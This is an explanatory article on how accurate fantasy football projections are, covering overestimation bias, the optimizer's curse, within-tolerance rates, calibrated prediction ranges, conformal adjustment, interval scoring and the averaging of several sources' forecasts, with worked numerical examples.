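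Season-long projections are more clearly too high. Fantasy Football Analytics' *Who Has the Best Fantasy Football Projections?* (2017), from Petersen's project, reports that projections were about 4 to 10 points too high at most positions in every season from 2012 to 2016. Missed games could explain all of this. A player who misses two games of a 16-game season loses an eighth of his points, which is 4 to 10 points for someone projected for about 30 to 80. Some projections, including those in Clay's 2026 guide and ESPN (2025), leave readers to adjust for missed games.

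### How dropping absent players distorts the check

One baseball study appears to show the opposite bias. *Optimizing Daily Fantasy Baseball Lineups* (Grody, Bansal and Ashqar, 2024) used SaberSim projections for June 1 to 11, 2019. The 408 players in its data averaged 9.55 points against a projected 8.41, so the projections look 1.14 points too low.

But the researchers had first deleted every player without a recorded score, after concluding that these players had not entered the game. Those players were presumably projected to score more than zero, so they fell short of their projections. The remaining 408 players beat their projections by 465 points in total. Restoring 55 deleted players with an average projection of 8.41, or 155 with an average projection of 3, would roughly cancel that surplus. Grody and colleagues do not report how many players they deleted.

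A good projection already allows for the chance that a player sits out, for example with a sore hamstring. If the typical player had an 88% chance of playing and averaged 9.55 points when he did, the right projection was 0.88 × 9.55 = 8.4 points. Excluding the players who sat out would make that correct projection look too low.

Grody and colleagues also judged the projections unreliable because a statistic that appears to be r² was only 0.19. A low r² means that the projections explain little of the variation in scores, which can also be true of calibrated projections, especially in a sport with as much luck as baseball.

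Dropping absentees can also change which forecaster looks better. When Jayanti removed six running backs and wide receivers who missed the whole 2025 season, ESPN's lead over the statistical model at those positions narrowed considerably. In the Princeton thesis, the model's lead shrank instead. A fair check of calibration includes every player who had a projection when the manager had to decide.

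Neither Jayanti's test nor Groos's can show whether Datascope's result from 2014 still holds. Jayanti compared rankings, which can't show whether projections are too high overall, because adding five points to every player's projection leaves the ranking unchanged. Groos reported errors only for players grouped by actual score, not by projection.

### Why the highest projection tends to disappoint

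Datascope's test began as an office bet. ESPN had projected 18.4 points for the receiver Kelvin Benjamin, who averaged 13 and had scored more than 18 only twice. A projection that high is more likely than most to be an overestimate, even if the source's projections are not too high on average.

Suppose two receivers both have a true average of 12 points, and a site's projection for each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, independently of the other. The higher projection is 14 unless both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. If a manager always starts the receiver with the higher projection, that projection averages 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13 points, but the receiver averages 12.

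Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) showed that, in decisions generally, anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The shortfall grows with the number of candidates. If the site's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest projection among three equally good receivers is too high by 1.7 points on average, and the highest among ten by 3.1. The shortfall is smaller when the candidates differ in quality. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures, but this pattern remained.

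The site in the example is unbiased in one sense, because its projections for a receiver who truly averages 12 will average 12. It is not calibrated, which is the other meaning of "unbiased". If it were, the receivers it projects for 14 would average 14 however a manager picked them, but they average only 12. A calibrated site with the same information would have projected both receivers for 12.

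The remedy is to shrink each projection towards the average for similar players. Suppose starting receivers' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points around 12, and the site's errors have a standard deviation of 2. Each projection should then keep 3²/(3² + 2²) = 0.69 of its distance from 12, so a projection of 18 becomes 16.2. This is the same correction as in the regression check, because a regression of results on these projections would have a slope of 0.69. According to a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates from the data how much to shrink.

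Shrinking every projection by the same share doesn't change their order, but shrinking less reliable projections more can change a decision. Suppose a rookie with an uncertain role has a projection of 15 that should shrink halfway toward 12, while a veteran has a projection of 14 that should shrink only 10% of the way. The shrunken projections are 13.5 and 13.8, so the veteran is the better choice.

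Real lineups tend to fall short of their projections, though the samples are small. *Optimizing the expected maximum of two linear functions* found the six-player lineup with the highest FantasyData projection for each of 16 contests in 2018. These lineups averaged 93.0 points against a projected 95.8, and 11 of the 16 fell short. But individual lineups missed by about 25 points in either direction, so the average gap of 2.8 could easily be luck.

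Ramezani and Dinh also chose Fantasy Premier League squads using simple forecasts from players' past scores. The squad based on an average that gave recent matches more weight was projected to score 65.6 points a round but averaged 60.1 over the next 12 rounds. The squad based on another forecasting method was projected to score 63.6 and averaged 61.9. Selection probably explains part of these gaps, but they kept each squad unchanged for all 12 rounds, so injuries and lost places in the team must also have lowered the scores.

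Choosing players by their results makes projections look too low. Over 30 days, Grody and colleagues compared the lineup with the highest projection, which averaged 144.6 projected points, with the best possible lineup in hindsight, which averaged 251.9 actual points. They blamed most of the 107-point gap on the projections. But the best lineup in hindsight consists mostly of players who had unusually good days, so even perfectly calibrated projections would leave a large gap. A fairer test would compare the 144.6 projected points with what those same lineups scored, which the paper does not report.

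## What does "within 7 points" tell you, and how does it differ from a calibrated range?

Most managers find the share of players who finish within 7 points of their projection easier to understand than a squared error. IBM and ESPN used that kind of figure to describe the system they ran for the 2018 NFL season. Baughman and colleagues report that 71% of scores fell within 7 points of the projection and 88.2% within 10.

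A "within 7 points" figure is a within-tolerance rate, the share of player-weeks in which the projection missed by no more than a chosen number of points. Players A to E in the earlier table had misses of 3, 2, 16, 4 and 0, so four of the five were within 7 points and the rate is 80%.

Baughman and colleagues do not state how many player-weeks they used to calculate their two percentages, or what rate a simpler forecast would have achieved on the same players. Their test data came from the 2017 season, so the percentages probably describe a trial on that season, not the live results of 2018.

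### How much the rate adds to the RMSE

The same system had an RMSE of 6.78. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the RMSE is the curve's standard deviation, and a reader can calculate the within-tolerance rates from it. Seven points is 1.03 standard deviations, which gives about 70%, and ten points is 1.47, which gives 86%. The reported rates of 71% and 88.2% are one or two percentage points higher, so a reader who already has the RMSE learns very little from them.

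The small excess might reflect the shape of the errors. A Laplace distribution with the same RMSE, which has more small misses and more huge ones than a bell curve, would put 77% of results within 7 points and 88% within 10. The reported 7-point rate is close to the bell curve's and the 10-point rate is close to the Laplace's, but two percentages aren't enough to conclude more.

The rate also changes little when forecasts improve. If errors follow a bell curve, cutting the RMSE from 7.0 to 6.5 would raise the share within 7 points only from 68% to 72%. With 1,000 player-weeks, chance alone can move a rate of this size by almost 3 percentage points in either direction.

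### Four faults

Nothing about the game makes 7 the right tolerance, and a different choice can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented forecasters with five player-weeks each:

| Forecaster | Misses | Within 3 | Within 7 | Within 10 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 5.64 |
| Second | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 5.25 |

A publisher who looks at the errors before choosing a tolerance can pick one that makes its projections look accurate. A vague tolerance makes this even easier. Baughman and colleagues also predicted which players would "boom", meaning beat their projection by an unusually large margin. They report that 90% of the players predicted to boom did so or came close, while the underlying classifier was 67% accurate. The two figures measure different things, but the 90% depends heavily on what counts as close.

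Seven points is also a much stricter test for some players than for others. A quarterback projected for 20 has to score between 13 and 27. A backup tight end projected for 3 only has to score 10 or fewer, which he will do in nearly every game. The tolerance could be proportional instead. Gneiting cites three statisticians who would accept a forecast of a patient's remaining lifetime if the truth lay between half and twice the forecast. In fantasy football, that would mean 10 to 40 for the quarterback and 1.5 to 6 for the tight end. But every positive projection would then fail whenever the player scored zero.

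Players who are easy to project therefore inflate the rate, just as they shrink the RMSE. Adding the fifteen benchwarmers from the earlier example to players A to E raises the rate from 80% to 95%. The effect is extreme in Fantasy Premier League. If 60% of players don't play and 25% play but score two points or fewer, as in the rough mix used earlier to interpret the test by Groos, a forecaster who projects 1 point for everybody would be within 2 points at least 85% of the time.

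The measure also counts every miss outside the tolerance the same, whether it is 8 points or 30. Player C was projected for 15 and scored 31. A projection of 0 would have been much worse, but the rate would still be 80%.

The least obvious fault is that, according to Gneiting, a forecaster gets the highest rate by projecting the midpoint of whichever band of the chosen width catches the most results, rather than the mean or median. Suppose a player is equally likely to score 2, 4, 6, 8 or 30. The mean is 10 and the median is 6, but the best projection for a band of plus or minus 3 is 5, because the band then runs from 2 to 8 and includes four of the five scores.

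| Tolerance | Best projection | Caught by the best | Caught by the median, 6 | Caught by the mean, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| ±7 | anything from 1 to 9 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| ±14 | 16 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The best projection depends on the tolerance. For this player, changing the tolerance moves it from 5 to 16, though his prospects stay the same. A manager adding up a lineup needs the 10. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proved that hit-or-miss scoring rewards only the midpoint of the best fixed-width band, and that essentially no other scoring rule rewards that midpoint.

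When errors are symmetrical with a single peak, the three answers are the same and the fault disappears, but fantasy scores often don't follow that pattern. For the receiver in the touchdown example, a band of plus or minus 3 around the mean of 14.4 includes only the score of 12. Raising the projection to 15 also brings in the 18, so the rate rises from 65% to 95%, while the RMSE gets slightly worse, from 3.50 to 3.55.

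A within-tolerance rate is still reasonable to publish next to the RMSE, because it gives a manager a sense of the odds that an RMSE of 6.78 does not. The publisher should choose the tolerance in advance and give a baseline's rate on the same players. If the players' scores in a test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, projecting the average for everyone would have an RMSE of 8 and land within 7 points 62% of the time. Against that baseline, 71% would be a modest but real improvement. The comparison is still crude. For players A to E, the projections and the recent-average baseline both landed within 7 points 80% of the time, although the projections had clearly lower squared error.

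### Ranges with a stated probability

A tolerance such as "within 7 points" has the same width for every player, and the share of results inside it varies. With a prediction interval, the forecaster chooses the share, say 80%, and makes each player's range as wide as needed to contain that share. At 80%, the range might be 8 to 16 points for a steady running back and 2 to 24 for an erratic receiver.

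The usual 80% range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the player's possible scores. If the percentiles are right, he scores below the range in one week out of ten and above it just as often. The share of results that fall inside their ranges is called the coverage, and the ranges are calibrated when the coverage matches the stated share, in this case 80%.

Fantasy sites usually call the two ends of the range the floor and the ceiling, but they define them differently. RotoViz's *A Different Kind of Projection* (2020) uses the 25th and 75th percentiles of what similar players did in past seasons. Baughman and colleagues use the 15th and 85th percentiles for ESPN's users, and *How We Calculate This*, from the small projection site CustomVenom, uses the 10th and 90th. The table applies all three definitions to a player projected for 12 points, assuming bell-shaped errors with a standard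 deviation of 7.

| Source | Percentiles | Stated share | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotoViz | 25th and 75th | 50% | 7.3 | 16.7 |
| Baughman and colleagues | 15th and 85th | 70% | 4.7 | 19.3 |
| CustomVenom | 10th and 90th | 80% | 3.0 | 21.0 |

So a manager can't sensibly compare a ceiling of 17 on one site with a ceiling of 21 on another. Half of all players should score outside the first kind of range.

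### Three ways to build a range

The simplest way to build a calibrated range is to sort the errors from, say, 500 earlier projections. If the 50th lowest is −8 and the 50th highest is +10, then 80% of those results fell between 8 points below the projection and 10 points above it. A player projected for 12 therefore gets a range of 4 to 22. This method doesn't assume a bell curve, so the range can be lopsided if the errors are.

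The drawback is that every player's range has the same width. A player projected for 5 would get −3 to 15, although scores below zero are rare. The forecaster can improve on this by using only the errors of similar players, such as receivers projected for 10 to 14 points, but the ends of the range are less reliable when the group is smaller. If errors have a standard deviation of 7, the 10th percentile of 500 errors is typically off by about half a point, and the 10th percentile of one player's 17 games by about 3 points. RotoViz uses a method of this kind, which finds similar past players and looks at how they did the following season. RotoViz acknowledges that such matching misses changes in a player's situation, such as Todd Gurley's move to the Atlanta Falcons in 2020.

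Quantile regression trains a model to predict a percentile directly. To get the 90th percentile instead of the mean, the forecaster replaces squared error in the training with the pinball loss. For a percentile level q (0.9 for the 90th), a predicted value x and a result y, the loss is

q × (y − x) if the result is above x,

(1 − q) × (x − y) if the result is below x.

Suppose the model puts a player's 90th percentile at 20. If he scores 25, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and if he scores 10, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Raising the estimate by one point adds 0.1 to the loss for each result below it and subtracts 0.9 for each result above it. These effects balance when nine results fall below the estimate for each one above, which is the 90th percentile. At a level of 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and minimizing it gives the median.

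A second model trained at 0.1 gives the other end of the range. Both models use the available information about the player, so the range can be narrow for a running back with a secure role and wide for a rookie. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends the method partly because almost any existing model can be adapted to it by changing only the loss. The Princeton thesis *Inside the Huddle* uses the method to get 80% ranges from its statistical model. The method is weakest at the extremes, where there is little data to learn from. In *Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk*, a study of how economists forecast bad years for national income, Bogani, Fontana and colleagues (2024) warn that standard versions are often poorly calibrated there.

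IBM's system used the third way, fitting a probability distribution to each player. It took his past scores and projections, or those of similar players if he had too few, and fitted 24 standard distributions to them, including the bell curve, the beta and the Rayleigh. It then drew 1,000 random scores from the best-fitting distribution and marked the 15th and 85th percentiles of the draws on a graph in ESPN's app.

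Using 1,000 draws adds little error. With a standard deviation of 7, it shifts each end of the range by about a third of a point. Picking the best of 24 shapes is riskier, because a regular player has at most 17 regular-season games a year. With so few scores, the best-fitting shape may reflect chance variation from last season, and the range will tend to be too narrow.

Some players' scores also don't follow a standard curve. Draft Sharks' *the danger of relying too heavily on projections* gives the example of a running back who backs up a heavily used starter and will probably be worth little, but has a small chance of being worth a great deal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that he scores 3 points in 88% of weeks and 17 in the other 12%, when the starter is hurt. A site that defines the ceiling as the 85th percentile would give him a ceiling of 3, and one that uses the 90th would give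 him 17. A smooth curve with one peak would put his ceiling somewhere in between, at a score he never gets. The manager needs to know both scores and how likely each is. For the same reason, Brehmer and Gneiting regard full probability distributions as the gold standard and ranges as a halfway stage.

### Conformal adjustment

Each of these methods can produce ranges that cover too few or too many results. Conformal adjustment corrects this using data the model has not seen. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced the version for quantile regression ranges, which takes only a few steps.

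Suppose a model has produced 80% ranges for nine past player-weeks that were not part of its training. For each one, measure how far the result fell outside the range. If the result was inside, the distance is negative and equals the gap to the nearer end. Sorted, the nine distances might be

−6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 9.

Six of the nine results fell inside their ranges, or 67% rather than the intended 80%. The correction is the eighth distance in the list, because 80% of one more than the number of cases is 0.8 × 10 = 8. That distance is 2, so every new range is extended by 2 points at each end, and a range of 6 to 16 becomes 4 to 18. If the eighth distance had been −1, every range would have become 1 point narrower at each end.

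*pintervals* (2026), a paper on software for building such ranges, explains the reasoning. If the new player-week is like the nine old ones, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten. So there is an 8 in 10 chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest old distance, in which case the widened range contains the result. This holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

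The coverage is at least 80%, and Bogani and colleagues note that it exceeds 80% by at most 1/(n + 1) for n past cases if there are no ties. Both bounds apply to the average coverage over all the samples of past cases that the forecaster might have drawn. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the formula for how much the true coverage varies from one sample to another. The standard deviation is 12 percentage points with nine cases and less than 2 with 500.

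Pasche and colleagues focus mainly on floods, where regulators demand very high confidence, and they point out that the method fails when there are too few past cases for the confidence level. For a 95% range with 17 past games, the rule would require the 18th smallest of 17 distances, which doesn't exist, so the range becomes infinite. One season is therefore too short to give a player his own 95% range, and the forecaster has to pool players. In ordinary conditions, conformal ranges come close to their target. On two real datasets in *PCS-UQ* (2025), ranges with a 90% target covered 90.6% and 90.1% of results. The underlying models were XGBoost, the same type as in the Princeton thesis.

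The assumption that new cases are like old ones is shaky over a football season, because injuries pile up, coaches change their minds about players, and some teams rest their starters in the last weeks. Bogani and colleagues say the guarantee fails for data ordered in time, though the adjustment still improved calibration in their simulations and in US growth data. A forecaster could recalculate the adjustment every week from recent errors, which should catch gradual changes but not sudden ones. Bogani and colleagues also adjust one end of the range at a time, which would suit a manager who is a heavy favourite this week and only cares about the low end.

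### Right overall, wrong for the stars

Neither conformal adjustment nor good overall coverage guarantees the right coverage for each kind of player. Suppose half the players in a pool are steady, with a standard deviation of 4 points in their projection errors, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 9. If every player gets a range of plus or minus 8.2 points, 80% of results fall inside, but the ranges cover 96% of results for steady players and only 64% for volatile ones. If the volatile players are mostly stars, the ranges are too narrow for the players managers look at most.

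Zeros make this worse. Suppose a backup scores nothing in 40% of his games. His 10th percentile is zero, and he almost never scores below zero, so a perfect 80% range from his 10th to his 90th percentile covers about 90% of his results. If half the pool is players like him and overall coverage is 80%, the ranges for everyone else cover only 70%. Coverage for a pool full of backups can therefore be 80% even when the ranges for the other players are too narrow.

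Brehmer and Gneiting show that when scores are whole numbers, as in Fantasy Premier League, several ranges can qualify as correct 80% ranges. In their example, the result is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with chances of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four ranges qualify, and they cover 80%, 90%, 90% and 100% of results. A standard test of coverage can therefore reject a perfect forecaster.

Forecasters can correct uneven coverage by checking it, and adjusting it if necessary, separately for groups of players, though this leaves fewer past cases in each group. The groups should depend on the projection or on something else known before the game. In *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026), the best model's 80% ranges covered 81.2% of electricity prices overall but only 64.0% of prices in the lowest group. Part of that shortfall may be a real failure, but the group seems to consist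 of periods in which the actual price turned out to be low. Even perfect ranges would cover fewer than 80% of those prices, because the results that fall below a range are mostly low ones. The forecaster's dilemma applies to ranges as much as to points, so any forecaster's ranges will have poor coverage among players who went on to score 30.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is easy to game, since a range of 0 to 60 points contains practically every score. In the electricity study a second model covered 83.2% of prices, slightly more than the first, but its ranges were 2.56 times as wide. Ranges need a score that takes in both coverage and width, and the standard one is the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from low to high with a stated share of 1 − α, it is

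(high − low) + (2/α) × (points by which the result fell below low, or rose above high).

A lower score is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point outside the range adds 10 to the score. If the range is 4 to 18 and the player gets 10 points, the score is 14, the width of the range. If he gets 24, he is 6 points above the range and the score is 14 + 10 × 6 = 74. If he gets 2, he is 2 points below it and the score is 34.

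With a multiplier of 10, the best floor and ceiling are the player's 10th and 90th percentiles. Raising the ceiling by a point adds 1 to the score every week and subtracts 10 in each week when he finishes above it, so it lowers the average score only if he finishes above it more than one week in ten. The same reasoning applies to the floor. The score is also 10 times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends. For the result of 24, these are 0.1 × 20 = 2 at the floor and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 at the ceiling, for a total of 7.4.

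The next table gives the average interval score for four ranges, each presented as an 80% range, assuming errors follow a bell curve with IBM's RMSE of 6.78.

| Range around the projection | Width | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 10 | 54% | 28.2 |
| ±7 | 14 | 70% | 24.6 |
| ±8.7 | 17.4 | 80% | 23.8 |
| ±15 | 30 | 97% | 30.6 |

The calibrated range scores best, but the slightly too narrow one is close behind, and it would take many player-weeks to tell them apart. Ranges that adapt to the player also score better. In the pool of steady and volatile players, giving everyone plus or minus 8.2 points yields an average score of 25.6. Giving each type its own correct 80% range improves the average to 22.8, with the same overall coverage.

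Brehmer and Gneiting found that Winkler's formula is essentially the only suitable one if misses on either side should count equally and adding the same number to every score and range should make no difference. It also remains valid for whole-number scores, where coverage tests fail. In their 0-to-3 example, all four ranges have the same expected score. But the formula gives forecasters no incentive to publish the shortest possible 80% range, which for lopsided fantasy scores would often start at zero and have a lower ceiling. They proved that no scoring rule rewards that range for the kinds of distributions that matter in practice.

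### How good are the published ranges?

Baughman and colleagues report that 83% of players were "within the high score range" and 71% within the low one, but they do not define these phrases, and the two most natural readings lead to opposite conclusions.

On one reading, 83% of players finished below the 85th-percentile mark and 71% finished above the 15th-percentile mark, when both figures should have been 85%. The upper mark was therefore about right, but 29% of players finished below the lower mark instead of 15%. Only 54% finished between the two marks (100 − 17 − 29), rather than the stated 70%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges were about a quarter too narrow and their centres about 1.4 points too high. Datascope found an overestimate of the same size in ESPN's 2014 projections for relevant players. This may well be a coincidence, but a forecast that starts from ESPN's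 numbers could easily inherit their bias.

On the other reading, the high range runs from the middle of the distribution to the ceiling, and the low range runs from the floor to the middle. Then 83% of the players who did better than the middle stayed under the ceiling, and 71% of those who did worse stayed above the floor. Both figures should be 70%, since 35 of every 50 players in each half should fall inside the range. On this reading, the floor was about right, the ceiling was too high, and the full range covered about 77% of players instead of 70%.

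The first reading seems more likely, because the marks on ESPN's graph were percentiles of the whole distribution, and because forecast ranges commonly contain fewer outcomes than they should. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested language models on forecasting quantities with 90% ranges. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of outcomes, and the worst covered 61.5%. But language models answering general questions are only weak evidence about a fitted distribution for running backs. Baughman and colleagues could have settled the question by reporting the share of scores that fell between the two marks.

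The Princeton thesis should be a better test, since it used 80% ranges from quantile regression and data from 32,900 player-weeks over four seasons. Its abstract describes the model's uncertainty measures as useful but doesn't give the ranges' coverage or width. If the seasons are about equal in size, the 2025 test season has some 8,000 player-weeks, enough to measure overall coverage to within about one percentage point. Coverage for the players managers might start would be more informative, because many of the others score zero or close to it, and a range that begins at zero covers them almost automatically.

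## Why does averaging projections reduce error, and how much can it help?

Two fantasy sites rarely project the same number of points for a player. Suppose one projects 12 points for a receiver and the other projects 16. A manager with no reason to prefer either site can pick one or use the average, 14. The table compares the two choices for four possible results.

| Result | Miss of the 12 | Miss of the 16 | Mean of the two misses | Miss of the average, 14 |
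|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

When the result falls between the two projections, as 13 or 15 does, one site is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll called this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. When the result is 20 or 5, both sites err in the same direction, so the average's error equals the mean of their errors. Averaging therefore never does worse than picking a site at random would on average, and it does better whenever the projections bracket the result. Larrick and Soll's experiments showed that people commonly expect the average of two estimates to be no more accurate than a typical single one.

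The rule follows from a fact about absolute values. For any two errors e₁ and e₂,

|(e₁ + e₂)/2| ≤ (|e₁| + |e₂|)/2.

This holds in every player-week, so it also holds for the MAE over a season. The same argument works for any number of sites, so if five sites have MAEs that average 5.5, the MAE of their averaged projection is at most 5.5.

The best site can still beat the average, as the second one does when the result is 20. Most of the sites can too, if one of the others is far off. Fantasy Football Analytics' *Decision Making in the Context of Uncertainty*, another chapter of Petersen's textbook, gives the example of a player who scores 74 after projections of 40, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 250. The average projection, 100, misses by 26. The forecasters miss by 39 on average, but the 250 inflates that figure, and half of them miss by 16 or less. The median projection, 85, misses by 11.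 In *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a study that included professional economic forecasts, the crowd beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of the experiments.

### What disagreement is worth

With squared error the gain has an exact size. For two projections,

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (half the gap between the projections)².

When the projections are 12 and 16 and the result is 20, the squared errors are 64 and 16, with a mean of 40. Half the gap between the projections is 2, so the squared error of their average is 40 − 2² = 36. This matches a direct calculation, since the average is 14 and misses by 6. Averaging helps here even though both projections are too low, because squaring gives the 8-point miss disproportionate weight.

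The reduction in squared error from averaging two sites' projections depends only on the gap between them, not on what the players score, so a manager can calculate it before the games are played. If both sites have an RMSE of 7.0 and their projections differ by 2 points (root-mean-square), averaging lowers the mean squared error from 49 to 48 and the RMSE to 6.93. Lowering the RMSE to 6.5 would require a difference of 5.2 points, which is large for players projected to score 8 to 20. Averaging two sites that publish nearly the same numbers can't reduce error much, however accurate they are.

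### Weighting two sources

If one site is better than the other, it seems natural to give it more weight. Bates and Granger worked out how much in 1969. Their paper made combining forecasts popular, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research.

Give the first source a weight of w and the second 1 − w. If neither is biased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, which are also their RMSEs. The error correlation ρ measures how closely the errors move together. The variance of the combined projection's error is

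w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

and it is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

With this weight, the combination is never worse than the better source. The formula assumes unbiased sources, so a forecaster should first subtract each site's average error. If both sites' projections are 1.4 points too high on average and nobody corrects them, any average of the two will also be 1.4 points too high.

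Here is what the formula gives for a site with an RMSE of 7.0 and another with 7.4.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the better site | RMSE with the best weights | RMSE with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 6.80 | 6.83 |
| 0.90 | 77% | 6.96 | 7.02 |
| 0.97 | 138% | 6.97 | 7.15 |

At a correlation of 0.90, the simple average is slightly worse than the better site alone. At 0.97, the best weight on the worse site is negative, so if the better site projects 12 and the worse one 16, the combination projects 10.5. This happens because the two sites make almost the same errors, but the worse site's are larger, so the truth tends to lie on the opposite side of the better projection from the worse one.

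The formula is hard to use in practice mainly because a small change in the correlation changes the best weight a lot, and nobody knows the correlation exactly.

### The limit set by luck

Forecasters' errors in sports projections are highly correlated, mostly because the same luck affects every forecaster. *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) splits each forecaster's error into a shared part that nobody could have forecast and a part specific to that forecaster.

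Suppose game luck has a standard deviation of 6.5 points and each site's own misjudgement has one of 2.6, unrelated to the other sites'. A single site then has an RMSE of √(6.5² + 2.6²) = 7.0. That is close to the 6.81 that Baughman and colleagues measured for ESPN's weekly projections, but the split between luck and misjudgement is a guess. For an average of n such sites,

RMSE = √(6.5² + 2.6²/n).

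Averaging two sites gives an error of 6.75 points, and averaging an unlimited number gives 6.5. Averaging many sites removes nearly all of the error from misjudgement but none of the error from luck, so it can reduce the total by at most half a point. Adding a second site achieves half of the possible reduction in squared error, and using five sites achieves 80%. Petersen likewise advises that 5 to 10 forecasters provide most of the benefit.

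Averaging can help even when the second site is much weaker than the first. If the first site's own misjudgement is 2.6, an equal average of the two beats the first site alone as long as the second site's misjudgement is below 4.5, or 1.73 times as large. With luck included, a second site at that limit would have an RMSE of 7.9, compared with 7.0 for the first. The average can still help because the two sites' misjudgements are independent and averaging halves the contribution of each.

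In this example, the errors of any two sites have a correlation of 0.86, although their misjudgements are unrelated. Two projections would fall on opposite sides of the result only 17% of the time. Elliott points out that such forecasters look like a herd because they are usually all too high or all too low, even though they may be spread evenly around the best possible forecast.

Petersen compared weekly projections from several sources and found that they were either all too high or all too low for 79% of player-weeks. If the sources' misjudgements were unrelated, the example would give 83% for two sources, 75% for three and 65% for five. So the 79% figure doesn't prove that the sources copy one another. Players who score zero also raise the figure, because every positive projection for them is too high.

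### Why real sources gain less

Experts do share misjudgements, though. They use the same injury reports, the same betting lines and many of the same statistics. Petersen notes that they can also see each other's projections and adjust their own. If every site expects a rookie to take over as the starter and the coach keeps the veteran, averaging more sites doesn't help. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on correcting for shared information, makes the general point that this kind of error doesn't shrink as the crowd grows.

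The effect on the example is large. In the table, luck stays at 6.5 and each site's misjudgement at 2.6, but the misjudgements can be correlated.

| Sites averaged | Unrelated misjudgements | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6.88 | 6.95 |
| 5 | 6.60 | 6.80 | 6.92 |
| Endlessly many | 6.50 | 6.75 | 6.90 |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging even infinitely many experts reduces the error by only a tenth of a point. This correlation has not been measured well for fantasy experts, but economics provides a comparison. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) studied growth forecasts from a long-running American survey of professional forecasters. After they estimated and removed the common, unforecastable part of the errors, the remaining misjudgements were positively correlated for every pair of forecasters, and highly correlated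 for most pairs.

Competition may have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues describe research by Lichtendahl and others on contests in which only the winner gets a prize. A forecaster's best strategy in such a contest is to exaggerate his private information and play down what everyone knows, which makes the forecasts more diverse and their average more accurate. Experts who want to win the FantasyPros accuracy contest have a similar reason to stand out, but it is unclear whether fantasy experts do this.

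### Equal weights or fitted weights?

Forecasters who calculate weights from past errors often do no better than those who use equal weights, even though the best weights can in theory only improve on equal ones. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, and Wang and colleagues conclude that simple averages are hard to beat across the literature. In the M4 competition, which tested methods on 100,000 data series, an equal-weight average came third for yearly series. Fitted weights can do better, however. The method that came second overall learned its weights from features of the series, but it had an enormous amount of data to learn from.

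The usual explanation is that fitted weights contain error. Elliott and Liao find that, in the best case, fitting weights for m sources on T past cases raises the expected squared error by a share of about (m − 1)/T. Fitted weights therefore beat a simple average only if the ideal weights would reduce the error by more than that.

Suppose five sites have typical errors of judgement of 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.2 points, unrelated to each other, and luck in players' scores adds the same typical error of 6.5 points to each site's projections. Their RMSEs run from 6.8 to 7.2. The ideal weights range from 31% on the best site to 12% on the worst, but they give an RMSE of 6.595, compared with 6.606 for equal weights. That reduces mean squared error by 0.33%.

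With four weeks of results for 150 players, T is 600, the penalty for fitting the weights is 4/600, or 0.67%, and the simple average is more accurate. After a full season, T is 2,550, the penalty is 0.16%, and the fitted weights are more accurate by less than a hundredth of a point. So estimation error explains the puzzle only early in a fantasy season. After that, the weights are estimated well enough, but they can improve on the simple average by almost nothing. Even this comparison favors the fitted weights, because it assumes that the sites' strengths never change, and a site that hires a new analyst in the summer may need new weights.

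Elliott's simulation shows the same thing more strongly. One of its three forecasters is much better than the other two, and the ideal weights are 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. When luck is small, with a standard deviation of 1, the simple average has a squared error 26% higher than the fitted combination. When the standard deviation is 3, the simple average's error is only 2% higher, and at 5 it is 1.5% lower. The fitted weights are about right, on average, in every case, so a forecaster could correctly calculate that one source deserves 75% and still gain nothing by using that weight.

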